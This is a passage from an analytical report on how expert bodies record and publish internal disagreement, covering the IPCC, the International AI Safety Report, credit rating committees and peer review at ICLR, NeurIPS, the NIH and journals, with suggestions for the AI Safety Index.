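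The scales can also lead to sentences that few people can follow. Skea cites one from the fifth assessment as "over-enthusiastic" in its use of likelihood language. The sentence describes emissions under countries' pledges as "not consistent with" pathways for which staying under 2°C of warming is "at least about as likely as not". A reader has to combine a negative, a minimum and a probability category to learn that the pledges fell short of the cheapest routes to the target.

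### Error, review and reform

The IPCC reformed its procedures after an error in its 2007 assessment. One paragraph relied on poorly substantiated estimates of when Himalayan glaciers would disappear, and in January 2010 the IPCC's leaders publicly regretted that the authors had not applied its standards properly. That year, the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures.

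According to Skea, the review led to revised procedures with a protocol for correcting errors, changes to governance, a conflict-of-interest policy and a communications strategy. The 2010 guidance on uncertainty also incorporated key parts of the council's recommendations. At a session in Kampala in November 2011, the IPCC made further decisions on subjects including the transparency of reviews, anonymous expert review and how governments approve summaries (IPCC, 2011).

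The error protocol covers mistakes that authors could have avoided with the information they had. It excludes differences of opinion and new interpretations of the evidence, so a critic who only weighs the studies differently can't use it to change a report. Scorecards also need to separate mistakes from disagreements.

When people disagree about whether a passage contains an error, the IPCC calls in reviewers who did not write the chapter and, if necessary, a committee of at least three independent experts. If those responsible agree that something is wrong but can't agree on a correction, the IPCC can publish a "contested erratum", signed by its chair, that reports the alleged error as unresolved. The Future of Life Institute could do something similar when a company disputes the evidence behind a grade and the institute can't settle the matter before publication.

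### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is the closest equivalent to the IPCC in AI safety. It reviews research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and how to manage those risks, but it does not grade companies. Governments backed the idea at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the UK government commissioned the report. Yoshua Bengio, who also commented on the first AI Safety Index, chairs it. He writes in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the IPCC inspired the project.

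In the interim edition of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), 75 experts write that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major" about capabilities, risks and ways to reduce them. For example, some thought a slowdown in progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely.

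These phrases show that experts disagree and what their positions are, but "some experts" could mean two people or thirty. The interim edition is better at giving reasons. It explains that experts' views on the risks often differ because they have different expectations about what society will do to limit those risks, how well those measures will work, and how fast AI will advance. Readers can use this explanation to work out which assumption to question.

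The interim edition also has a separate page headed "Differing views", after the chair's note. Neither of the two full editions lists such a page in its contents:

| Edition | Contributors | Statement that contributors disagree | "Differing views" page |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, interim | 75 | Yes | Yes |
| January 2025 | 96 | Yes | None listed |
| February 2026 | Over 100 | Not in its description of the report | None listed |

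*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) repeats that the experts continue to disagree, so the missing page does not prove that everyone agreed. The writers may have dealt with the differences in the chapters, or nobody may have asked for a separate statement.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also changed the wording, writing that by 2030 progress could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. The 2024 summary listed much the same possibilities but assigned them to groups of experts. Without those groups, readers can't tell whether each expert is unsure or whether several confident experts contradict each other. But the 2026 edition uses new forecasts and scenarios from outside organisations to make the possibilities more specific.

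The expert panel for the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* was nominated by about 30 countries and several international organisations. In 2024 its members commented on the report's scope and later on the full draft. DSIT's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* says that the panel "oversaw" the work, and that the report highlighted areas of "uncertainty, consensus or dissent". But the independent experts who wrote it had full discretion over the content, and the chair had ultimate responsibility.

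Later publications define the role more narrowly. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an update from October of that year, states that the panel "provided technical feedback only", and the 2026 edition uses the same words. Panel members don't approve the text line by line, as governments do at the IPCC, and the 2026 description of the process mentions no right to have an objection recorded. Every full edition carries a disclaimer that it doesn't represent, or doesn't necessarily represent, the views of any particular contributor. A panel member's name in the report therefore isn't evidence that the member agrees with a given finding.

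The 2026 edition also received comments from senior advisers, civil society groups and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and incorporated feedback "where appropriate". The description of this process does not mention publishing the comments or the writers' replies. If both were published, as they are at the IPCC, readers could see what the companies had asked to change and whether the writers agreed.

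## Do credit rating committees reveal how their members voted?

Credit rating committees do not normally publish their members' votes, and some do not record them. A credit rating is a letter grade for how likely a borrower, such as a company or government, is to repay its debts. The scale runs from AAA down to D, and each step, such as the one from AA+ to AA, is called a notch. As with the AI Safety Index, a small group of experts usually reads a file of evidence and agrees on a grade or votes on one.

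The three largest agencies, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, publish a lot about their procedures, including how large a committee must be and who may sit on it, but investors cannot find out whether a committee's members agreed.

### From recommendation to rating

According to Fitch Ratings' *The Rating Process* (2023), managers first assign a primary and a secondary analyst to the borrower. The analysts study its finances, usually meet its management, and write a file for the committee with a recommended rating, the main reasons for it and an analysis of what could change it.

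The committee normally has five to nine voting members. One chairs the meeting and makes sure it follows the agency's rules, and at least one must come from outside the borrower's immediate sector or region. The members discuss the recommendation, and the chair can suspend the meeting if they need more information.

Fitch's committees decide by consensus. A member who can't accept the consensus must start an internal appeal, and the chair must start one if the committee can't reach a consensus. A new committee, with at least two new members, then considers the original file and a summary of the appeal, typically within two business days. One of the new members can appeal again, and a majority can decide only in that second appeal.

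Fitch does not record individual votes or views unless a voting member appeals. A member who would have preferred A+ to AA− may decide that one notch isn't worth a second meeting, and that preference then goes unrecorded. The procedure therefore records strong objections but not mild ones, even though several mild objections could show that a rating was a close call.

Rating committees at Moody's and S&P vote on the analyst's recommendation, but the agencies do not normally include the vote count when they announce a rating. *Core Principles for the Conduct of Rating Committees* (Moody's, 2011) calls for a majority decision after "full consideration of dissenting or controversial views", and for committees chosen partly for their diversity of opinion. Moody's also agreed with the US Department of Justice to require analysts to meet internal standards before they can vote.

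Before publishing a rating, Fitch tells the borrower the result and its main reasons. It also generally gives the borrower at least 24 hours to check the draft announcement for factual errors and confidential information. The borrower can ask for an appeal but has no right to one. Fitch grants an appeal only if the borrower supplies new and relevant information in time. The appeal committee consists of the original chair, some of the original members, and senior analysts who were not at the first meeting.

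If the second committee reaches a different decision, Fitch says in the announcement that the rating changed after an appeal. It does not publish the original rating, so readers cannot tell which committee was more favourable or by how much. Since the second committee had new information, the change may not reflect disagreement about the original evidence.

### What happens in the room

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises rating agencies, observed live and simulated meetings for its *Credit Rating Agencies multi-firm review* (2025). No individual at any of the agencies it met could veto a decision. The FCA praised the practice of voting in reverse order of seniority, so that junior members vote before they know what their bosses think.

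The review also found problems that a vote count would not show. Members who joined remotely spoke less and challenged the recommendation less than those in the room. Some chairs asked whether members had had enough time to read the file, which the FCA took as a sign that preparation needed attention. In some cases, ineligible staff took part, against the agencies' own policies.

A unanimous vote could therefore mean that every member found the case convincing, or that half the committee had skimmed the file and could not hear the discussion clearly. The FCA could assess this because it observed the committees. It does not name the agencies or say how many it sampled, so its findings don't show how common these problems are or which agencies have them.

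### What agencies must record and publish

Regulators in the United States, the European Union and India have different rules about disagreement. Only India's explicitly require agencies to record it.

| | Must keep on file | Must publish | Treatment of dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Names of analysts and approvers, work papers, communications about the rating | Methods, limits of the data, most important assumptions | No specific requirement |
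| European Union | Names of analysts and approvers, internal files and work papers | Names of the lead analyst and main approver, key reasons, and a summary of committee minutes when a government's rating changes | No specific requirement |
| India | Signed minutes of each committee decision | Rules on voting and recording dissent, and a standard press release | In the minutes, but not in the press release template |

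In the United States, *Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations*, a part of the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), generally requires agencies to keep a list of records for three years and give them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on request. The list includes internal emails about a rating but no record of votes or dissent. If a committee member objects by email, the SEC can find the objection later, but an objection made aloud may leave no record.

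If a statistical model played a substantial part in rating a security backed by a pool of assets, such as mortgages, the same rules require the agency to record the reason for any material difference between the model's rating and its final one. The agency has no equivalent duty to explain why a committee overruled one of its own members.

The SEC's *Disclosure requirements*, in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), cover what agencies must publish with a rating. The item headed as information on the rating's "uncertainty" concerns the quality and limits of the data. Another item is more useful for seeing where experts might differ, because it requires the agency to name up to five assumptions that would affect the rating most if they proved wrong, and to show the effect with examples. Investors can then see which assumptions matter, but not whether anyone on the committee doubted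 them.

India's securities regulator, SEBI, requires agencies to record dissent in meeting minutes. Under SEBI's *Enhanced Standards for Credit Rating Agencies (CRAs)* (2016), the rating committee's chair must sign a summary of each meeting that lists who attended, the rating, the key issues discussed and "Dissent (if any)" by any member. Internal auditors must check that agencies record dissents. The agency's board then reviews the audit report, and SEBI receives the auditor's observations, the board's comments and details of any corrective action.

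SEBI also makes agencies publish their system for voting and recording dissent, but not the dissents themselves. Its template for press releases covers the reasons for the rating, the borrower's strengths and weaknesses, and three years of rating history. The template is a minimum, so an agency could add that one member disagreed.

TaxGuru's *Master Circular for Credit Rating Agencies* (2025) reports that SEBI has since replaced its earlier circulars with a new one that compiles them. The practice continues at least at Acuité, an Indian agency. Its *Functioning of Rating Committee*, updated in December 2025, provides for majority votes, a casting vote for the chair and a note of any dissent in the minutes. It also tells members not to quote a colleague's recommendation or decision outside the committee.

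Another Indian regulator, which oversees the country's international financial centres, tightened its rules in July 2026. According to TaxGuru (2026), agencies there must keep records detailed enough to reconstruct how they reached a rating. A full reconstruction would presumably include any serious objections.

Under SEBI's rules, agencies record disagreement for their supervisor but keep it from the public. Fitch, however, normally keeps no record of how members voted, so even a supervisor would have to attend the meeting to learn who disagreed.

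### What Europe's published minutes contain

The EU requires the most public disclosure about committee meetings. Under a 2013 regulation, an agency that changes its rating of a government, or the outlook for that rating, must publish a detailed report that includes "a summary of minutes of the meeting of the rating committee". The regulation does not specify what the summary should contain, so an agency can comply without mentioning a vote or an objection.

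The summaries have usually been formulaic. S&P has used much the same paragraph for many countries, stating that the primary analyst explained the recommendation and that the chair gave every voting member a chance to speak. Moody's has listed the main points of the discussion, such as whether a country's economic strength had materially changed. Some of its announcements also list other views, but these tend to be further observations about the country rather than objections to the rating.

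The requirement doesn't apply when an agency leaves both the rating and the outlook unchanged, even if the committee came close to changing them. Fitch Ratings' *Fitch Affirms Germany at 'AAA'; Outlook Stable* (2025) is an example. Fitch's statistical model had scored Germany at the equivalent of AA+, one notch below its existing rating. The committee considered the decline "potentially a temporary or unsustainable deterioration", so it started its analysis from AAA instead.

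Experts could easily disagree about that decision. In the same announcement, Fitch cut its estimate of Germany's potential growth from 1.1 to 0.6 percent a year and said it expected government debt to rise to 65.8 percent of GDP in 2026. Germany's debt ratio was already the highest of any AAA-rated country. But Germany could borrow very cheaply and had reduced its debt by more than 20 percent of GDP in the decade before the pandemic.

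Fitch names the two analysts and the committee's chair, and readers can see that the committee disagreed with the model. They can't see whether every member thought the decline was temporary or whether some wanted to accept the lower score. The names don't reveal individual views either, because Fitch describes its ratings as collective work for which no individual is solely responsible.

### Outlooks and watches

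Agencies often attach an outlook to a rating. A negative outlook means a downgrade is more likely than usual over the next year or two, and a positive outlook means an upgrade is. A watch listing means the rating may change sooner, often because of a specific event such as a merger. Fitch may also place an existing rating on watch if it has not finished reviewing a borrower's appeal within two days.

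These signals describe what might happen to the borrower and its rating. A unanimous committee can give a company a negative outlook because a large debt falls due next year, while a committee split between an A and an A− can give a stable outlook because nobody expects the company to change.

A negative outlook could also be a compromise between members who want to downgrade a borrower now and members who want to wait. The published outlook would look the same either way. EU rules require agencies to state the period in which they expect a change (EU Monitor, *Annexes to COM(2011)747*, 2011), but not how many members expect it.

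### Split ratings

The clearest public sign of disagreement is a split rating, in which two agencies give the same borrower different ratings. In August 2011, for example, S&P cut the United States from AAA to AA+, while Moody's and Fitch kept it at their top rating. Fitch made the equivalent cut in 2023 and Moody's in 2025. For the 12 years until Fitch's cut, anyone could see that S&P rated the country lower than the other two did, and could read each agency's reasons.

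A single split can exaggerate or hide a disagreement because agencies round their judgments to whole notches. Suppose two agencies' underlying estimates always differ by a fifth of a notch. They publish different ratings only if the boundary between two notches falls between their estimates. If borrowers are spread evenly along the scale, this happens to about one borrower in five:

share of borrowers with split ratings = gap between the two estimates, in notches

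The formula works for gaps of up to one notch. With a gap of 0.9, the agencies still publish the same rating for one borrower in ten, even though they disagree about that borrower much more than agencies that split over a gap of 0.2. A single split is therefore weak evidence of how far apart the agencies are, but the share of splits across many borrowers is a reasonable measure.

In *Rating Banks*, Morgan (2002) used that share to investigate whether banks are unusually hard to judge. The study compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of several thousand new US bonds issued between 1983 and 1993. If two agencies apply similar methods to every industry but disagree more often about one, outsiders probably find that industry's risks harder to see.

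The agencies split more often over banks and insurers than over other companies, and the same agency more consistently gave the lower rating. Among banks, disagreement was greater for those with more loans and trading assets, whose risks are hard to observe or easy to change, and high debt made it worse. The comparison among banks is more persuasive evidence because it links disagreement to what banks own, not just to their industry.

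*Testing for Opaqueness in the European Banking Industry* (Iannotta, 2006) applied the method to 2,473 European bonds issued between 1993 and 2003. It also found that banks were more likely to receive split ratings, after allowing for differences in risk.

Other measures lead to a different conclusion. *Market Evidence on the Opaqueness of Banking Firms' Assets* (Flannery, Kwan and Nimalendran, 2004) examined how shares trade, since investors should trade more cautiously in a company that is hard to assess from outside. Shares in large US banks traded much like those of similar-sized companies outside finance. Rating agencies may therefore find banks harder to judge than shareholders do, or may disagree more about how to judge them. For instance, Moody's ratings take account of how much creditors would lose in a default, while S&P has traditionally put more weight on how likely a default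 is.

Investors seem to treat a split as a sign of uncertainty. *Split Bond Ratings and Information Opacity Premiums* (Livingston and Zhou, 2010) found that bonds with split ratings paid about 0.07 percentage points more interest than other bonds of similar credit risk. The difference is small, but it suggests that investors learn something from the disagreement that they would not learn from an average of the two ratings.

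Split ratings still reveal nothing about disagreement inside each agency. If two agencies' committees each voted four to three for an A, the public would see only that both agencies gave an A.

### Optimistic and pessimistic analysts

Researchers have also used differences between agencies to study individual analysts. In *Does Rating Analyst Subjectivity Affect Corporate Debt Pricing?*, Fracassi, Petry and Tate (2016) compared ratings that different agencies gave the same US company at the same time, so the company's finances could not explain any gap between them. They followed named analysts across several companies to estimate whether each analyst tended to give higher or lower ratings than analysts at other agencies.

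It found that some analysts were consistently optimistic and others consistently pessimistic, much like the hawks and doves among medical examiners. Although a committee decides the rating, its discussion evidently does not remove all of the lead analyst's influence. One likely reason is that the lead analyst writes the recommendation and selects much of the evidence the other members read.

Analysts' pessimism led investors to demand more interest from the companies they rated. The difference tended to shrink later, which suggests that investors had initially trusted the rating too much. The effect was largest for companies that are hard for outsiders to assess. Analysts also became more optimistic and less accurate the longer they covered a company, while those with an MBA produced better ratings.

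Agencies do not assign analysts at random, so some of an analyst's apparent pessimism could reflect the sectors or types of company they cover. Comparing the same company across agencies removes much of this problem, but an agency might still assign its strictest analysts to the companies it worries about most.

The results on long coverage support the EU's rotation rules. According to EU Monitor, a lead analyst may generally work on the same borrower for no more than four years and must then stop for two years. Rotation limits how long one analyst's bias can affect a borrower, but the next analyst may be just as biased in the other direction.

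Fracassi and colleagues detected these leanings without seeing any committee's votes, because they had the analysts' names and enough companies rated by more than one agency. The AI Safety Index names its reviewers but averages their grades, so nobody outside the institute can tell which reviewers tend to grade harshly.

### What AI safety ratings could borrow

The Future of Life Institute must already have a better record of disagreement than Fitch usually has, because it can't calculate an average without each reviewer's grades. An independent auditor could inspect those grades and the written justifications under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor could then check that the averages were correct and that a view attributed to "reviewers" came from more than one of them.

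This would protect reviewers who fear reprisals from a company they gave a failing grade. But the public would have to trust the auditor, and would not learn how widely the grades varied unless the auditor reported it. India's rules have the same limitation. They help a supervisor check that an agency recorded dissent, but investors see the same press release whether the committee was unanimous or split.

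A scorecard could also copy the American rule on assumptions. If a company's C in Safety Frameworks depends on the assumption that it will keep its promise to run outside tests, the publisher could say so and give the grade the company would receive if it broke that promise. Readers who doubt the promise would then know how to adjust the grade, even if the publisher disclosed nothing about individual reviewers.

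Several independent raters would be more useful to the public, but only if they measured the same thing. S&P, Moody's and Fitch all rate the risk that borrowers won't repay, on scales that investors can match notch for notch. Existing AI ratings measure different things. AI raters also share some of their evidence, which makes agreement between them less informative.

Funding a second rater is also difficult. Borrowers pay for most credit ratings, and Fitch Ratings generally charges between $1,000 and $750,000 for each bond or other debt issue. These fees support several agencies but also give them a reason to please the companies they rate. Nonprofit scorecards avoid this conflict if they take no money from AI developers, but they then need other funding for work that partly duplicates another rater's.

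Even with two comparable scorecards, nine companies would be too few to repeat Morgan's analysis, which needed thousands of bonds. But if one panel gave Meta a B for governance and another, using separately gathered evidence, gave it a D, readers could still compare the two explanations to see whether the panels disagreed about the facts or about how much those facts mattered.

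## How does peer review show split verdicts?

In peer review, researchers judge one another's papers and grant applications. Outsiders can see more of a split verdict in some kinds of review than in others. Several machine learning conferences publish each reviewer's score with the decision. The US National Institutes of Health shows grant applicants some of their reviewers' scores but doesn't show the public any. Journals that make their reviews public publish the written reports, usually without scores.

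### Conferences that publish every score

Many machine learning conferences use OpenReview, a website that collects reviews and can publish them. An accepted paper's page typically shows each anonymous reviewer's overall score, confidence score and written review. Below them are the authors' replies and a meta-review, in which the area chair responsible for the paper explains the decision. At the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, NeurIPS (2026), overall scores run from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), and confidence scores run from 1 (an educated guess) to 5 (absolute certainty).

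Conferences differ mainly in what they do with rejected papers. In *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025) call the policies closed, partially open and fully open. Reviewers remain anonymous to the authors and the public under all three.

| Conference | Reviews of accepted papers | Reviews of rejected papers | When reviews appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | Public | Public | Before the decision |
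| NeurIPS | Public | Public if the authors agree | After the decision |
| ICML | Public since 2025 | Public in 2025 if the authors agreed | After the decision |

ICLR also attaches authors' names to rejected papers at the end of the process. ICML kept all reviews private until 2025 and now publishes those of accepted papers to improve accountability.

Individual scores reveal differences that an average would hide. ICLR 2027 uses a four-point scale, and by November 6, 2026, 8,557 of its papers had three scores with a mean of 2.33. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, counted the three ways in which reviewers had produced that mean:

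| Scores | Papers | Range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3 | 7,667 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 1, 3, 3 | 675 | 2 | 1.15 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 215 | 3 | 1.53 |

Anyone can pick out the 215 papers that received both the highest and the lowest possible score, and read the reviewers' reasons.

Reviewers' confidence scores are less useful than they look. In Arbuzov and colleagues' model, the judgments of two confident reviewers correlated at about 0.27 at ICLR 2023, compared with 0.20 for two less confident ones. By 2025 the correlations were 0.20 and 0.16. NeurIPS advises area chairs not to rely on confidence scores, which may partly reflect personality.

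Area chairs do not have to follow the scores. At NeurIPS, a chair who wants to overrule unanimous reviewers should write a justification as thorough as a full review. A split alone seems to reduce a paper's chances of acceptance only slightly. Huang (2026) found in *The Review Lottery* that at ICLR, an extra point of standard deviation in a paper's scores lowered its chances about as much as a 0.04-point drop in its mean score.

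### Two committees for the same papers

A paper's published scores show how much its reviewers disagreed, but not what other reviewers would have decided. NeurIPS has tested this twice by having two committees review the same papers.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the first experiment, which they ran as the conference's chairs in 2014. They randomly chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions and randomly divided the reviewers into two committees, each with its own area chairs. Both committees reviewed the chosen papers independently, and each paper's authors replied to both. The conference accepted a paper if either committee did.

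*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger repeat of the experiment, run in 2021. This time the committees did not know which papers had a second set of reviewers.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the analysis | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 |
| Rejected by both | 101 | 462 |
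| Withdrawn by the authors after reviews | Not counted | 118 |
| Conflicting decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Conflicts expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Acceptances that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |

Conflicts on about a quarter of the papers imply that roughly half the accepted papers would have been different with other reviewers. The committees agreed on many rejections, which keeps the overall conflict rate low, but this says nothing about the accepted papers. For those, the calculation is:

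share of acceptances that the other committee rejected = conflicting decisions ÷ acceptances by both committees combined

In 2021, two committees reviewed the same set of papers. One accepted 206 and the other 195, and 203 of those 401 acceptances (50.6 percent) were for papers that the other committee rejected. A paper rejected by one committee had only a 14.9 percent chance of acceptance by the other.

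The conflict rate fell slightly between 2014 and 2021, probably because Beygelzimer and colleagues counted the 118 withdrawn papers as cases without a conflict. Without those papers, the 2021 rate is 203 out of 764, or 26.6 percent, slightly higher than in 2014.

Some of the conflicts were close calls. Area chairs had marked which decisions could reasonably go the other way, and allowing for those marks reduces the 2021 conflict rate to 16.0 percent. But on 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous. Readers given only one committee's scores would have seen no disagreement about whether to accept the paper. Similar grades within one panel are therefore limited evidence that other experts would agree with it.

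The committees also rarely agreed on the best papers. One chose 29 for the conference's two highest categories and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Reviewers for an AI safety scorecard could disagree in a similar way if several companies with good practices compete for first place.

Cortes and Lawrence also estimated where the differences in the 2014 scores came from. They divided each score into a part that reviewers shared (variance 1.28), a part due to the reviewer's severity (0.24), and a part specific to that reviewer's opinion of that paper (1.27). Severity accounted for about 9 percent of the total variance, so correcting for it would have left most of the disagreement in place.

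They did not conclude that conferences should eliminate such differences. Two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references, but both would choose badly. If mistakes are inevitable, some variety among reviewers can keep the same kind of paper from being rejected every time.

### Newer measurements

More recent estimates use public scores to simulate a second committee. Huang did this with 134,912 reviews of 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025, and estimated that two committees would reach different decisions on 20 to 25 percent of papers, with no reliable trend over the nine years. The method probably underestimates disagreement somewhat. With four reviewers on each committee, it predicted conflicts on 21.9 percent of decided papers in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, but the actual figure was 26.6 percent.

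Arbuzov and colleagues did find a decline in agreement, but only in first-round scores, which reviewers give before the authors reply. In their model, two reviewers' judgments of the same paper correlated at 0.27 in 2023 and 0.19 in 2027. If ICLR had accepted the top 32 percent of papers by first-round score, a rerun with new reviewers would have kept 56 percent of the accepted papers in 2023 and 47 percent in 2027, compared with 32 percent under random selection. Huang used final scores, and Arbuzov and colleagues found no trend in those either, so the two studies are compatible.

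Between 2023 and 2025, the variance in scores between papers fell by a third, from 0.73 to 0.49, because fewer papers received high scores. This lowered the intraclass correlation from 0.24 to 0.19. Reviewers did not disagree more about individual papers; the variance among one paper's scores fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05.

In 2027, ICLR also had fewer reviews per paper and replaced its six-level scale with a four-level one. Arbuzov and colleagues attribute most of that year's drop in the quality of their simulated selection to these two changes. A coarse scale produces many ties, and 21 percent of the simulated papers had a mean score exactly at the cutoff.

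*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that independent reviewers ranked two papers in the same order 61 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

### What happens to the lone critic

The scores visible after a decision usually understate how much the reviewers disagreed at first. Reviewers can change their scores after reading the authors' reply and the other reviews, and OpenReview then overwrites the earlier scores, as Huang points out.

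Arbuzov and colleagues compared archived first-round scores with the final ones. On ICLR 2025 papers that the authors did not withdraw, reviewers raised 30 percent of their scores and lowered 1.5 percent. The correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33. Reviewers raised half of the scores that were more than 2.5 points below the rest, but lowered only one in twenty of those at least that far above.

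About three in ten of the remaining papers had one review that scored at least two points below each of the others. Half of these low-scoring reviewers raised their scores, and ICLR accepted 53 percent of those papers, compared with 19 percent of the papers whose low-scoring reviewer didn't. The records don't show whether the higher scores led to the acceptances or whether some reviewers changed their scores once the outcome was clear.

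A critical reviewer may raise a score because the authors have corrected a misunderstanding, or because continuing to disagree with colleagues is uncomfortable. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated similar score changes without giving the reviewers any new information. The reviewers agreed more, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32 percent fell from 61.3 to 57.7 percent. Real author replies contain new information, so the actual effect could be better.

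The 2021 NeurIPS experiment gives some reason to doubt that discussion among reviewers mainly corrects errors. The correlation between two committees' average scores for the same papers was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 afterwards. If discussion had mainly corrected errors, the correlation should have risen more.

Publishing scores from both stages would let readers see these changes. ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service for research on language and computing, allows for this in its *Update to ARR Data Collection License Agreements* (2026). It collects scores from before and after the authors' reply if participants agree to donate them. It may release the data for accepted papers after acceptance, and for other papers two years after submission.

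### How the NIH combines a panel's scores

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds much of the medical research in the United States. NIH assigns each grant application to at least three reviewers, mostly from outside the federal government. They write critiques and give preliminary scores from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The panel then meets to discuss the stronger applications.

After the discussion, every eligible member, including those not assigned to review the application, gives an overall impact score. The NIH averages these scores and multiplies by 10. In an example from NIAID, the NIH institute for allergy and infectious diseases, an average of 1.3 becomes 13. Some applications also get a percentile, which compares them with other applications.

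This panel mean doesn't show how far the members disagreed, but applicants also receive a summary statement. According to *Scoring and Summary Statements*, guidance from the NIH's neurology institute (NINDS), the official who runs the meeting prepares this document, which includes the reviewers' critiques and an account of any discussion. Each critique begins with a table of criterion scores, according to the NIH's *scoring system and procedure*, so an applicant can see whether one assigned reviewer rated the methods much lower than another did. Applicants don't see each member's final overall score, and the summary statement isn't public.

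Panel members may score outside the range that the assigned reviewers set. The NIH expects members who plan to do this to tell the whole committee their opinions, and the chair and the official running the meeting should make sure that members hear all opinions before final scoring. A member who thinks a popular application deserves a 7 should therefore explain why while colleagues can still change their scores.

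This rule does more to prevent members from silently giving unusual scores than anything in the AI Safety Index, whose publisher makes written justifications optional. But people outside the room may still not learn of the objection. The applicant depends on the official's account of the discussion, which may mention the disagreement without showing how many members disagreed. Having to speak up may also discourage a member from giving an unusual score they would have given in private.

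### Do grant reviewers agree at all?

Pier and colleagues published the best-known study of NIH reviewers, *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications*, in 2018. They recreated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications for cancer research.

Pier and colleagues found no agreement among reviewers on the quality of the applications, either in their scores or in their written critiques. Two scores for the same application were no more alike, on average, than two scores for different applications. Reviewers also differed in how they converted strengths and weaknesses into a score. The outcome of a review seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research.

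The main objection is that the applications were all good. The NIH had funded 16 of them at the first attempt and the other nine after the researchers revised and resubmitted them. As with companies that all deserve about a C, similar applications make for a low intraclass correlation:

| | Variance between applications | Variance from reviewers | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
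| Best submissions only | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.09 |

The reviewers in this invented example disagree equally in both rows. Statisticians call the effect "range restriction", and it also explains the fall in agreement at ICLR up to 2025. Using real grant reviews, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee showed in 2021 that estimates of agreement based on only the best applications can easily be zero even if reviewers can tell good applications from bad ones across the full range. Pier and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence that reviewers can't recognise a poor application.

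Funding agencies have to choose among the better applications, so it matters how well review scores predict success among them. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a reanalysis of 130,000 NIH grants that compared review scores with the later success of the research. The scores had some predictive value for the top 2 percent, but almost none between the top 2 and 20 percent, where the funding cutoff typically falls. Across the whole top 20 percent, the scores had an AUC (a measure of predictive accuracy) of 0.54, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

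*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* found a similar pattern among pairs of reviewers, using a hypothetical funding cutoff. The pairs agreed on the funding decision for 81 to 82 percent of the weaker applications but only 33 to 35 percent of the top-scoring ones. Part of the gap is due to chance, since reviewers who rarely give top scores will often happen to reject the same application. Reviewers with more expertise did not agree more often.

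Studies with a wider range of applications generally find some agreement, though not much. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites intraclass correlations of 0.18 to 0.37 for average ratings in nine US National Science Foundation programmes. At the Austrian Science Fund, they were 0.38 to 0.55. Individual reviewers' ratings would have been less consistent than these average ratings.

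It is also hard to predict which reviewers will disagree. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and tested factors such as expertise, experience and research field. Reviewers of the same gender disagreed somewhat less, but most effects were small. To find out how far its panel disagrees, a publisher is better off measuring the spread than guessing from the members' backgrounds.

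### Published reports in journals

Journals have traditionally shown reviewers' reports only to editors, authors and sometimes the other reviewers. Some now publish the reports with the paper. *Nature* gave authors this option in 2020 and now does it automatically for all research papers it publishes that were submitted on or after June 16, 2025. According to *Transparent peer review (TPR) now standard* (2025), the journal releases the reports and the authors' responses, but names reviewers only if they wish to be named.

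Readers of published review reports can see that one reviewer doubted the main experiment while another was satisfied, and how the authors answered. They can then judge whether the objection was serious, which scores alone don't let them do. But there is no simple way to measure disagreement across hundreds of papers, because someone would first have to interpret the reports.

The policy also covers only papers that *Nature* publishes. If an editor sides with one hostile reviewer against two favourable ones and rejects a paper, the reports stay private. The public files therefore mostly contain disagreements that authors resolved or editors considered tolerable. ICLR avoids this bias by publishing the reviews of rejected papers.

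*eLife*, a journal for biology and medicine, publishes both reviewers' individual views and a joint one. Since 2023, it has published the papers it sends for review without accepting or rejecting them. Each paper comes with public reviews and a short assessment that the editors and reviewers agree on. The assessment rates the importance of the findings and the strength of the evidence using a fixed set of words, such as "important" and "solid".

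The joint assessment merges reviewers' views much as a panel mean does. If one reviewer considers the evidence convincing and another considers it incomplete, readers of the assessment may see only the word "solid". They can usually look for the disagreement in the separate reviews below it. But sometimes the reviewers also write a joint public review, and then readers can't tell which reviewer raised an objection or whether the others shared it.

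If the Future of Life Institute published its reviewers' comments under labels such as "Reviewer 3", readers of the AI Safety Index could at least see whether several criticisms came from the same person.

### Scores without names

ICLR publishes its reviewers' scores without their names, so a scorecard could also publish its reviewers' grades without saying who gave them. The Future of Life Institute names its seven reviewers but does not publish their grades.

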